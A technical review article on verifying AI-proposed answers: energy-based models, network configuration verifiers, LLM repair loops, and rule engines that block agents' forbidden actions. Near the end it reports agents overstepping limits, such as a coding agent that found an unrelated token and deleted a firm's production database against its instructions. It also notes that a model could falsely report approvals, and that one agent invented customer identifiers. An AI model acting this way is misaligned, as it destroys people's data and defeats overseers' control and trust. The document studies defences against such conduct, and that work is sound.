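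Wrong answers usually ended with a higher energy and kept changing, so the energy is a useful warning. It doesn't prove that an answer is right, because some runs settled at what the paper calls "spurious minima", points where the gradient vanishes but the answer is wrong. Even a perfect search can fail if the energy function is wrong. In a test on finding the shortest path through a maze, an early version of the function gave negative values to cells on the path, so a long detour could score better than the shortest route. The researchers changed the formula so that these values could not be negative. They could see the mistake because they knew what a shortest path was. An operator who relies on a learned energy because nobody can state the rule would find such a mistake much harder to notice.

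With the new formula, the model solved 88.3% of 1,000 mazes in the best of five runs. An answer counted as correct only if it matched one particular shortest path, so some of the paths marked wrong may have been just as short.

The model also coloured graphs without error, so that no two connected points shared a colour. Engineers face a similar problem when they assign radio channels to neighbouring cells in a mobile network. But the test graphs had only eight or ten points and three colours. Ten points allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 colourings, few enough for a simple program to try them all.

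The headline figure of 345 times less computing is relative to another small neural model that ran 128 times per puzzle. The paper does not compare its model with a complete solver or a language model. Every Sudoku in the test had exactly one solution, so the test did not measure whether the model can recognise an impossible problem. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the method will work for larger models and less structured tasks.

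### Wrong answers, refusals and speed

A success rate of 96.2% means about 38 failures in 1,000 decisions. A controller that makes a decision every five minutes would fail about 11 times a day at this rate, and about twice a week at a 99.9% success rate. A complete solver that finishes in time makes no errors on the same rules.

An exact check can stop wrong answers from taking effect. For Sudoku, a short program confirms that the clues are unchanged and that each of the 27 groups contains every digit. The check rejects the 38 failures, so the operator needs another way to decide in those cases. If a solver then spends 10 seconds on each, the average decision takes 0.313 + 0.038 × 10 ≈ 0.7 seconds, but those 38 take more than 10 seconds. The average could be higher in practice, because the problems the model fails on may also be hard for the solver.

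The same check would protect a language model equally well, though at the demonstration's success rate it would reject about 98 of every 100 proposals. The guarantee therefore comes from the check, and an energy-based model has to be compared with a language model on how often and how quickly it produces proposals that pass.

Speed could still be an advantage. Meta gave up exact solving for its largest server assignments because the solver took too long, and a fast model that proposes good answers could be valuable there if a program checks them. Extra computing may also help with unfamiliar problems. *Energy-Based Transformers Are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone et al., 2026) found that additional refinement improved results more on data further from the training data, but a larger improvement does not mean that the final answers were reliable.

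Learned energies may be more useful where nobody can write the constraint down. In Hillmann's example, a company supplies data on stable and unstable molecules, and Kona learns what distinguishes them. In a data centre, a model might similarly learn from past records which combinations of pump vibration, temperature and load tend to precede a breakdown.

Engineers can add such an energy to others, since a low total means an answer does well on all of them. Dai and Du warn that the result depends on how accurate the parts are and how they are scaled relative to each other. Suppose one energy adds 4 points because a plan overloads a cable, and another subtracts 6 because it saves electricity. The total falls by 2 points, so the plan is rated as better despite the overload. It would be safer to keep the cable's limit as a hard constraint and use the learned energy only to choose among plans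 that meet it.

### From Sudoku to a power grid

Logical Intelligence argues that an architecture that cannot solve Sudoku will not be able to supervise industrial control systems. This does not follow if the architecture can call a solver, and success at Sudoku does not show that a model can run a power grid.

Sudoku has complete rules that never change, and its clues are always correct. A power grid operator works with demand forecasts and with measurements that may be late or wrong. New lines and power stations change the size of the problem, and at times there may be no way to supply everyone. Each action also affects the next decision, and a mistake can harm people.

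The Sudoku results support the narrower claim that a small model can learn the interactions among many constraints and quickly revise a whole answer to fit them. This ability could be useful in network control, but the Sudoku success rates do not apply there. Sudoku is also a poor example of the need for a learned energy, because its rules are easy to write down and a simple program can solve it exactly.

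A pilot in energy or telecoms could provide much better evidence. The company could compare Kona with a complete solver and with a language model that has access to that solver, using the same records from a real network. These would include layouts that Kona had not met in training and cases with no valid answer. The useful figures would be the share of proposals that pass an exact check, how far the valid ones are from the best possible answer, and how long the slowest 1% take.

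## Checking network changes before they are applied

The effect of a proposed network change is hard to judge by reading the change. Each router has its own configuration file, often thousands of lines long, and the path that traffic takes depends on how all the files interact. For *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) built 231 faulty networks. The faults changed 0.44% of the configuration lines on average, but in the worst case they altered almost half of the network's forwarding properties. *Astragalus* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that configuration errors caused 35.4% of network incidents over five years at a large, unnamed cloud provider.

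Network verifiers calculate the effect of a change by representing the network as either a function on packets or a logical formula.

### Forwarding as a function on packets

Every packet begins with a header, a string of bits that includes its source and destination addresses. In *Header Space Analysis*, Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012) ignore what the bits mean and treat a header of *L* bits as a point in the space {0,1}ᴸ. A set of packets is then a region of this space. They write regions using the wildcard x, so 10xx stands for the four 4-bit headers that start with 10.

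Each device becomes a transfer function *T*. It takes a header *h* that arrives on port *p* and returns the headers and ports that come out:

*T*(*h*, *p*) = {(*h*₁, *p*₁), (*h*₂, *p*₂), …}

The result is empty if the device drops the packet, and it has several members if the device sends out several copies. The function can also rewrite the header, for example to replace a private address with a public one. A second function, Γ, describes the cables, which carry a packet from one port to another unchanged.

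A program can apply these functions to a whole region of headers at once. Suppose guests can send any header in 0xxx. The first router forwards only 01xx towards the billing servers, and a firewall then drops x11x. Subtracting x11x from 01xx leaves 010x, so packets with the headers 0100 and 0101 still get through. An engineer who tested the firewall with only the packet 0110 would see it dropped and might conclude that guests could not reach the billing servers.

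The set of packets that can travel from *a* to *b* is the union of what survives on each path:

*R*(*a*→*b*) = ⋃ *T*ₙ(Γ(*T*ₙ₋₁(… Γ(*T*₁(*h*, *p*)) …)))

The union covers every path from *a* to *b*, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ are the devices along the path, and *h* starts as the region of all headers that *a* can send. Three common requirements now have exact definitions:

- *Reachability*: *R*(*a*→*b*) is not empty, so at least some packets get from *a* to *b*. A stricter version requires every packet with *b*'s address to arrive.
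- *Isolation*: *R*(*a*→*b*) is empty.
- *Loop freedom*: no packet ever returns to the same port with the same header. If Φ is one hop (a cable followed by a device), there are no *h*, *p* and *k* ≥ 1 for which Φᵏ(*h*, *p*) contains (*h*, *p*). This definition leaves out the hop counter in real headers, which routers lower at each hop so that they eventually discard a looping packet.

When a packet reaches a place it should not, the program can run the functions backwards to find the header the sender used. On Stanford University's backbone network, Kazemian and colleagues' software found all forwarding loops in less than 10 minutes and checked reachability between two subnets in 13 seconds. Five optimisations made it about 100,000 times faster than a simple implementation.

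Collecting the rules from every device also takes time, and the network may change in the meantime. In a software-defined network, a central program already has a view of all the rules. In *Real time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis*, Kazemian, Chang and colleagues use this view to check each proposed change before it takes effect.

### From configuration files to forwarding rules

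In a traditional network, engineers write configuration files, and the routers work out the forwarding rules by exchanging messages. Under the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which joins separate networks, a router announces the blocks of addresses, called prefixes, that it can reach. Its neighbours choose among the announcements they receive and pass on their choices. The same files can therefore produce different rules when a cable breaks or an outside network announces something new. Beckett, Gupta and colleagues (2017) point out in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* that header space analysis checks only the currently installed rules, so it finds an error only after the network has produced it.

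Batfish works from the configuration files, so it can find errors before the files reach the routers. Fogel, Fung and colleagues designed it to answer "what if" questions and to produce actual packets that violate a requirement (*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*). The engineer supplies the files and one environment, which specifies the failed links and the announcements from outside. Batfish simulates the routers until their route choices stop changing, then analyses the resulting forwarding rules. Each run covers one environment, so checking a network of 100 links when intact and under every single and double link failure takes 5,051 runs (1 + 100 + 4,950). Each possible combination of outside announcements would require that many runs.

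Minesweeper, the tool that Beckett and colleagues built, avoids this list by translating the files into a logical formula *N*. The formula has variables for the packet, the state of each link, the outside announcements and the route each router chooses, and every solution of *N* is a state in which routing has settled. To check a property *P*, the tool gives a solver the formula

*N* ∧ ¬*P*,

which describes a settled state where *P* is false. A solution is a *counterexample*, a specific case in which the network breaks the requirement. If the solver proves that there is no solution, *P* holds in every settled state that the formula covers.

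The formula has to include all the routes together because they interfere with each other. Beckett and colleagues give an example with two border routers and three outside neighbours, and ask whether a subnet's traffic always leaves through neighbour N1. If the analysis considers only the route from N1, the answer is yes. Adding the route from N2, which the first router prefers to N1's, changes the answer to no. With all three routes included, the correct answer is yes, because the second router prefers N3's route to N2's and so never passes N2's route to the first router.

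Minesweeper checked four properties on 152 real networks from a large cloud provider and found 120 violations. Some would have let an outside neighbour hijack the address that engineers use to manage a router by announcing the right route. On artificial networks with hundreds of routers, the tool verified properties in under five minutes, partly because simplifying the formula made verification up to 460 times faster.

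These running times depend heavily on how the formula is written. In *Self-evolving network verifiers*, Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026) had two AI coding agents each extend the same verifier to handle networks divided into areas. Both versions gave the same verdicts. On a network of 18 routers, one took 0.16 seconds to prove that traffic would survive any single link failure, while the other had not finished after 20 minutes because it considered many paths that could not occur.

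### Trials in an emulator or digital twin

Batfish and Minesweeper both rely on hand-written models of how routers behave. An emulator instead runs the actual router software on ordinary computers connected by virtual links. A digital twin also tracks the state of the live network. With either one, an engineer loads the proposed configuration, waits for routing to settle and observes the result.

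Such a trial can reveal behaviour that is missing from the written model, but it covers only one run. If the engineer cuts one of 100 virtual cables and the network reroutes the traffic, the trial does not guarantee that the network would also cope with a cut to any of the other 99. The engineer can also copy the forwarding rules out of the emulator and analyse them for all possible packets, but the resulting proof holds only for the environment in the trial.

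| Method | What it examines | Packets covered | Environments covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header space analysis | Installed forwarding rules | All | The present one |
| Batfish | Configuration files, with a model of the routers | All | One per run |
| Minesweeper | Configuration files, with a model of the routers | All | All that the formula describes |
| Emulator or digital twin | Configuration files, with real router software | Those sent in the trial, or all if a verifier analyses the rules afterwards | One per run |

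Developers of language-model systems have mostly tested network changes through emulation or simulation. Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca (2025), in *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, compared ten systems and tools in this area, including their own. Six used these methods, and two verified configurations before deployment.

### Verification in service

Large operators already use verifiers routinely. Alibaba uses one called Hoyan for its wide-area network, and Protogeros and colleagues note that the company continuously compares Hoyan's model with the live network to find errors in the model.

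Gu and colleagues give running times for their unnamed provider, whose production network has about 1,000 to 10,000 devices. Verification usually finishes within three minutes, and the provider's simulator calculates the forwarding rules for 2,000 devices within five seconds. But in 45.8% of incidents, engineers needed more than 10 minutes to locate and fix the problem, and the longest repair took five hours.

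Many smaller operators do not verify their networks at all. In a survey that Protogeros and colleagues cite, the most common reason was that the tools do not support the protocols and features operators use. Engineers have to add each feature to a verifier by hand, and a new software release can change how routers implement it.

### An example with two internet providers

Since verification takes minutes and repair can take hours, an attractive approach is to have a language model write the repair and a verifier check it.

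Suppose a company's border router connects to two internet providers, A and B. The company must not carry traffic between them, because other people's data would fill its links. If the router accidentally repeated A's route announcements to B, B could send traffic for A's customers through the company's network.

Engineers usually prevent this with *communities*, which are tags that routers attach to announcements. The company's router tags every route from A with 65000:1 and every route from B with 65000:2. It then drops routes with the first tag before announcing anything to B, and routes with the second tag before announcing anything to A. An operator describes this policy to a language model, which drafts a configuration. The part that handles routes from A to B is:

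```
route-map FROM-A permit 10

ip community-list 1 permit 65000:1
route-map TO-B deny 10
 match community 1
route-map TO-B permit 20
```

The first line accepts all routes from A. The lines below it drop every route with A's tag and announce everything else to B. This filter is correct, but the draft never attaches the tag. The loop finds and repairs the error as follows:

1. The verifier checks the syntax and finds nothing wrong.
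2. It searches for a route that comes from A and goes out to B. Under the draft, a route goes out to B if it does not have the tag 65000:1. The solver finds one, an announcement from A for the prefix 198.51.100.0/24 with no tags.
3. A short program turns this counterexample into a sentence for the model: "The router announces 198.51.100.0/24, learned from provider A, to provider B, but should drop it."
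4. The model adds the line `set community 65000:1 additive` under FROM-A.
5. The verifier searches again. A leaking route would have to come from A, which now means that it has the tag, and it would also have to lack the tag to pass the filter. No route can do both, so the solver proves that none leaks from A to B.

A trial with one announcement from A would also have exposed the missing tag. But after the repair, a successful trial would have covered only the announcements it included, whereas the proof covers every prefix.

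The verifier must run the same check from B to A. It also needs a second requirement, that both providers receive the company's own addresses. Otherwise, the model could satisfy the first requirement with a router that announces nothing.

### Verified Prompt Programming

Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested such a loop with GPT-4 in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* and called the method Verified Prompt Programming. Their larger task had the same no-transit rule as the example. A central router connected to a customer and six other routers, and those six routers connected to internet providers.

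Each draft went through three checks. Batfish looked for syntax errors, a small program compared the draft with the planned connections and addresses, and Batfish then searched for routes that broke the policy. A program the researchers called a "humanizer" described each error in a sentence and sent it to GPT-4. If GPT-4 could not correct the error after several attempts, a person stepped in.

The form of the feedback made a large difference. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the policy for the whole network and then showed it a packet that violated the policy, it alternated between wrong strategies. It did better when they gave each router its own rule, because the verifier could then identify the router and filter that contained an error. Batfish then simulated the whole network to check that the rules together enforced the policy.

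This task took 12 automated prompts and two human ones, a ratio of 6. In the other task, GPT-4 translated a configuration from the format used by Cisco routers to the one used by Juniper routers. This task needed no separate specification because a tool called Campion could compare the translation with the original. The translation took about 20 automated prompts and two human ones, a ratio of 10. Both tasks ended with configurations that passed all the checks.

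One of the errors that a person had to help fix would also arise in the example if the company added a third provider. The router would then have to withhold from B any route with A's tag *or* the third provider's tag. GPT-4 wrote filters that dropped a route only if it had *all* the listed tags. Batfish produced a correct counterexample, but GPT-4 could not use it to fix the filters. A person had to tell it to put each condition in a separate block.

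The ratios are early evidence from two small tasks, and the researchers pasted in the automated prompts by hand because they had no access to GPT-4's programming interface. A higher ratio is not always better, because a model that made twice as many mistakes, all of which the verifier could explain to it, would have scored about twice as high.

### Drafting and repair in 2025 and 2026

*GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (Qi, Yu and Huang, 2025) describes a system that adds a memory of solved cases to the loop. A small neural network finds the solved case whose layout most resembles the new network's, and the language model writes a configuration with this case as a guide. A program then starts the network in containers (isolated software environments on one computer), applies the configuration and reports what failed.

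GraphCue passed 54.0% of 628 test cases within five attempts and 88.2% within 20, leaving 74 unsolved. Without a similar case in the prompt, it passed 71.8% within 20 attempts. 95% of attempts finished within 9 seconds. The program that the paper calls a "verifier" tests each configuration in a trial run, checking that the routers connect and that selected pairs of endpoints can communicate. Passing this test does not prove that a configuration is correct, so the 88.2% figure is only a pass rate for these trials.

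Repairing a large existing network is harder. Cornetto, a benchmark by Protogeros and colleagues, uses networks with 20 to 754 routers and up to eight simultaneous faults. Batfish computes how the repaired network forwards traffic, and a program checks the result against the properties of the original, healthy network. Nine language models proposed repairs without seeing the verifier's results. The best, GPT-5.2, fully repaired 25.5% of the networks without breaking anything else. Claude 4.5 Opus fully repaired 24.3% and did less damage when it failed. Stronger models have appeared since, so current models would probably do better.

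Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, tested four language models, including GPT-5 mini from the Cornetto test, as agents that could open files, make edits and run the verifier in up to 30 steps. They scored each repair on all the properties that were broken at the start or that the repair newly broke. The fix score is the percentage of these properties that the agent restored, and the regression rate is the percentage that it newly broke.

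| GPT-5 mini as an agent | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier during the work | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| Verifier available | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Verifier available, all files supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |

The verifier reduced the damage, but the agent also repaired less. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the feedback made the agent's edits more cautious. Verifier calls probably also used up steps that the agent needed for reading files and making edits. When it had all the files from the start (last row), it repaired more than before with no extra damage. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did worse with all the files at once.

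The regression rate stayed above zero because the agent could ignore the verifier, and the benchmark accepted whatever the agent had written when it ran out of steps. An operator can instead require the check and reject any repair that breaks a working property. This would prevent any listed property from getting worse, to the extent that the verifier's model is accurate, but it would leave more faults for engineers to fix.

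The loop also works without a language model. Astragalus, the tool that Gu and colleagues developed, starts by looking for suspicious lines. For each line, it calculates

suspicion = *f* / (*f* + *s*),

where *f* is the share of failing prefixes whose routes involve the line, and *s* is the share of working prefixes whose routes do. A line that affects every failing prefix and half of the working ones scores 1 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67. The tool then removes or changes suspicious lines, or inserts new ones, often copying values from routers with the same role. The verifier tests each candidate, and the search continues from any that reduces the number of errors.

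Astragalus repaired 97.5% of the errors researchers inserted into a real network, in an average of about 7 seconds. It also found valid repairs for seven recent incidents or unwanted changes in the provider's production network, each in under six minutes. This approach suits simple mistakes in networks with many similar routers. Each of the seven real repairs changed at most three lines, and the correct values already existed elsewhere in the network. The results are not comparable with the Cornetto scores because the networks and faults differed.

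A repair can pass the verifier and still be a poor one. Gu and colleagues tried an older tool, AED, which gives the whole repair problem to a solver. In one case, it restored a lost connection by adding a static route and left the actual mistake in place. The repair met the specification, but the next engineer would have had to understand both the original mistake and the added route.

*Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Confucius, a framework that Meta uses to manage its networks with language models. By the time of the paper, Confucius had been in operation for two years and supported more than 60 applications. It breaks a task into steps with fixed dependencies, calls Meta's existing management tools and passes critical operations through the company's established network checks. Its wide adoption suggests that engineers find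 it useful, but does not measure how often its proposals are correct. *MeshAgent* applies constraints earlier, while the language model is still writing. It extracts invariants from sample requests and uses them both to guide the model and to check the result.

### What a passing check leaves open

A router may not behave as the verifier's model predicts. When Protogeros and colleagues asked coding agents to add a BGP feature to a verifier, the agents first followed the published standard. The reference implementation applied two of the tie-breaking rules in the opposite order, and the agents corrected their model only after tests exposed the difference. Adding each of three features cost $19 to $42, and the final versions agreed with their references on all 544 to 648 tests. This is much cheaper than expert labour, but a proof from such a verifier still depends on a model that has only passed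 tests. An emulator running the real router software can expose some of these differences, but not faulty chips or faults that appear only under heavy traffic.

Checking reachability also doesn't show whether links can handle the load. Suppose two links can each carry 10 gigabits per second and each carries 7. If one fails, the other receives 14 and has to drop 4. A verifier would correctly report that every destination is still reachable, because a path exists for every packet.

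Minesweeper also misses faults that occur while routing is changing, because its formula describes only states in which routing has settled. After a cable breaks, the routers need time to agree on new routes, and packets can loop or disappear in the meantime. If routing never settles, *N* has no solution, so *N* ∧ ¬*P* has none either, and the network passes every check although it never works properly. Asadli and colleagues suggest giving agents live routing tables and packet traces, which would help them diagnose temporary faults and poor performance.

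Finally, a correct new configuration can cause an outage while the controller is installing it, a risk that Bilal and colleagues also stress. Suppose router A sends internet traffic through router B, which has the connection to the provider. The company adds a connection at A and wants both routers to use it instead. Neither the old nor the new configuration contains a loop. But if B changes first, it sends packets to A while A is still sending them to B, and the packets circulate between the two routers until A changes. Changing A first avoids this loop.

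A verifier can check the intermediate states of an update as well as the final one. With 20 routers, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of old and new configurations, but changing the routers one at a time in a fixed order produces only 19 intermediate states. To keep to that order, the controller has to wait for each router to finish, and for routing to settle, before it changes the next. If it sends all 20 changes at once, any of the million combinations may occur.

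## Rules that block an agent's forbidden actions

A network verifier may need minutes to check one new configuration. In that time, an LLM agent repairing a service can issue dozens of commands, most of them for other actions, such as restarting programs, reading logs or deleting old disks. The language model writes each action as a tool call, such as a request to delete the database db-17, and an ordinary program executes it. A rule engine placed between the model and that program can permit or deny every call. Its rules are hard constraints, unlike instructions in the prompt, because the program never receives a call that the engine has denied.

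### Permission rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has offered such an engine since March 2026 as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each of an agent's tool calls and checks it against a set of policies. Security staff can change the policies without editing the agent's code.

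The policies are in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. Suppose an agent may delete databases in staging, which is a test copy of the live system, but only when it is working for an employee:

```
permit (principal,
        action == Action::"DeleteDatabase",
        resource)
when   { context.input.environment == "staging" };

forbid (principal,
        action == Action::"DeleteDatabase",
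        resource)
unless { principal.hasTag("role") &&
         principal.getTag("role") == "employee" };
```

The engine denies any request that no policy permits. A policy that forbids a request overrides any that permit it, whatever order the policies are in. An employee's request to delete a production database fails because no policy permits it. A contractor's request to delete a staging database fails because the second policy forbids it, even though the first permits it.

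The condition on the user is more trustworthy than the condition on the environment. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that facts about the user come from the login system, where the model cannot alter them, while the inputs come from the model's own tool call. The environment is one of those inputs, so if the model labels a production database "staging" and the tool looks only at the database's identifier, the tool will delete the production database. Listing the staging databases' identifiers in the policy would be safer.

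According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. This can let through a request that an ignored forbid should have blocked, though ignoring a permit can only lead to a false refusal. If the second policy above left out the `hasTag` test, a user with no role would cause an error, the engine would skip the forbid, and the first policy would permit the deletion. AgentCore checks new policies against a description of the available tools, which catches many such mistakes in advance.

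When an agent requests its list of tools, the gateway can also leave out any tool that the policies would always deny, so that tool does not appear in the model's input.

A policy can include inexact conditions. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes policies that test a confidence score from AWS's content filters. The engine applies the threshold exactly, but the score is an estimate, so a harmful request with a low score passes.

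### Checking the rules with a solver

A large company may have hundreds of policies, and their combined effect is hard to predict. Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, so a program can translate every policy into a formula for a solver. AgentCore does this when staff write policies or attach them to a gateway. The solver can find a policy that never permits anything, for example because it requires a customer to be both "gold" and "platinum". It can also find a policy that permits everything, or a permit policy that a forbid policy completely overrides.

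It can compare two versions of the rules as well. Let *O*(*r*) be true if the old policies permit a request *r*, and *N*(*r*) if the new ones do. The solver looks for a request that satisfies

*N*(*r*) ∧ ¬*O*(*r*).

An exact check can prove that a new version of the rules permits nothing that the old version denied. In an example from AWS, an agent may give a discount on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. An edit narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks stricter.

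AWS had used the same idea before agents. Its Zelkova tool translates the access policies of ordinary cloud accounts into formulas and can prove, for instance, that no outsider can read a company's stored files. *Cedar* (2024) reports that Cedar's designers also proved properties of the language itself, using the proof checker Lean.

A solver can check rules only against each other or against a stated property. If a language model drafts a policy from a plain-language request, the draft can be consistent and still differ from what the person meant.

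### Rules about the order of actions

A Cedar policy cannot on its own enforce the rule "delete a production database only after a verified backup and a second person's approval", because it evaluates each request without a record of earlier ones. Another component would have to log the backup and the approval and supply them to the policy as facts.

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for the order of events. For every database *d*, the rule becomes

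**G** ( delete(*d*) ∧ production(*d*) → **O** verified(*d*) ∧ **O** approved(*d*) ).

**G** means "at every step", and **O** means "at least once before now". The other terms need exact definitions. Let verified(*d*) be true at the step where a test restore of a backup of *d* succeeds. Let approved(*d*) be true when someone other than the person who started the task approves the deletion. Suppose Ana asks an agent to retire the production database `orders`:

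| Step | Permitted trace | Forbidden trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent backs up `orders` | The agent backs up `orders` |
| 2 | A test restore of the backup succeeds | Ana approves the deletion |
| 3 | Ben approves the deletion | The agent requests the deletion, and the engine denies it |
| 4 | The agent requests the deletion, and the engine permits it | |

In the forbidden trace, nobody has tested the backup, and Ana cannot be the second person because she started the task. At each step, the engine needs to check only two yes-or-no records per database instead of rereading the whole history. It permits the deletion when both are "yes".

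The rule in the worked example has a weakness, which is that "at least once before now" never expires. If someone later creates a new production database called `orders`, the old backup and approval still count. A better rule would clear both records after each deletion and ignore any backup older than, say, an hour. The records must also come from the backup and approval systems, because if the engine accepted the model's own statements, the model could satisfy the rule by falsely reporting a backup and Ben's approval.

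Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, created a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, a list of checks and a response:

```
rule @protect_production
trigger
    delete_database
check
    is_production
    !has_backup_and_approval
enforce
    stop
end
```

The response applies only if every check is true. Besides stopping the agent, a rule can ask the user, make the model reconsider, or run a fixed action, such as starting the missing backup. AgentSpec has no temporal operators, but each check is a short Python function that can search the agent's earlier steps. An engineer can therefore express almost any condition, but a solver cannot analyse these functions as easily as a Cedar policy.

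In tests on coding agents, AgentSpec's rules intercepted more than 90% of risky programs and added milliseconds of delay. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested, which favours the rules. They also inspected the flagged programs, which total 333 by their counts, and let 58 run because these could do no harm. An engine that stopped every flagged program would have wrongly stopped those 58. For a household robot, the rules eliminated all the hazardous actions in the test, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

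*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system whose rules can use operators such as "before" and "after". One of its rules for a shop's customer service lets an agent open an order only if the agent has already identified the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. A solver checks each tool call against the rules while the model is still writing it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and has the model write a different call. Commercial models do not provide the probabilities that this requires, so for them Agent-C discards the whole call and asks for another.

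### Two deletions in live systems

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, was down in one region of mainland China for about 13 hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026). The *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and re-create the environment". Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* repeats a senior AWS employee's statement that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention" and that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

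Amazon disputes this account and blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the company adds that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless users configure it differently. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

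The two sides disagree about the cause, but the same rule would address both accounts. It would forbid any person or program using that role from deleting a production environment without a second engineer's approval. The AWS staff who manage the role's permissions would have had to write this rule, and Amazon says those permissions were themselves the mistake. If someone had first specified that the role should not allow the deletion, a solver could have shown that it did.

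The second incident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a login problem while working in staging. The agent searched for an access token, a string that proves a caller's permissions, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway, the company's cloud provider, a command that deleted the storage volume holding the production database. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume also held the backups, and the newest other copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

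Crane blames both suppliers. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested, but nothing enforced this rule. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Railway's API did not require confirmation.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion request carried a valid token, so the API executed it as it would have for any script. Tokens with narrower permissions existed, but Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make that choice obvious. The website delayed every volume deletion by 48 hours, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

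A rule in an agent gateway would probably not have prevented the deletion. The agent ran a general command that contacted Railway directly, rather than using a tool that PocketOS had set up for deleting databases, and a gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it. PocketOS could have blocked the agent's commands from reaching unapproved addresses, but only if someone there had foreseen the problem.

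A narrower token might not have helped either. The account, workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab lists give access to different systems but allow the same operations. If the domains belonged to the live service, an agent with a token limited to that service could still have deleted its volume. For a token to block the deletion, Railway would have had to offer one that allowed only domain changes.

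The rule about backups and approval would have stopped the deletion if Railway had enforced it in the interface and worded it precisely. A rule that covers only "delete database" misses a command that deletes the underlying volume, and the copies on the same volume would have satisfied a requirement for any recent backup. Railway's delay is a simpler remedy because nobody has to decide which deletions are legitimate.

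### Blocked actions and completed tasks

The share of unsafe actions that an engine blocks is not enough to judge the engine, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. The *safe success rate* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. If an agent correctly completes 25 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 20 of those 25, its safe success rate is 5%.

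Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found that checking actions at run time was the most mature way to enforce rules on agents. Two of the results they highlight are less relevant to exact rules than they first appear. One is from a study of ProbGuard, a monitor that uses past runs to estimate how likely a violation is and intervenes when the risk is too high, rather than applying fixed rules. It reduced a household agent's unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agent still completed 80% of its tasks.

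*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models as customer service agents for a simulated airline and shop. The agents had to follow written procedures, such as confirming a customer's identity. A verifier reviewed every proposed action and sent violations back for revision. With one model in the shop, the verifier intercepted 94% of the actions that broke a rule, but the agent completed almost no tasks safely.

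| Model and setting | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The safe success rate was already close to zero without a verifier and never fell when the researchers added one, so the figures do not support Dantas and colleagues' summary that enforcement reduces it. Agents with a verifier did use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, an increase that Sah and colleagues call the "verifier tax".

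The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, not an exact rule engine, and after three rejections in a row the system let the last proposal through, although this was rare. The most common violation was an invented identifier. In one case, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. A language model that reads the call has trouble telling a real identifier from an invented one. An ordinary program could do so by checking that each identifier appeared in an earlier tool result, as Sah and colleagues propose.

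Agent-C's results on the same family of tests were far better. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules from 66.1% to 70.6%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the share of tasks completed within the rules from 71.8% to 75.2%. Kamath and colleagues used much stronger models as well as exact rules, so a comparison with the verifier study cannot separate the two effects. But their results do show that strict enforcement need not reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, at least when the system helps the model find a permitted alternative.

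All this evidence is weak. Dantas and colleagues rated it using GRADE, a scale from medical research, and gave both the verifier tax and the 100% compliance of systems such as Agent-C the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. The tests covered shops, airlines, household robots and cars rather than networks or clouds.

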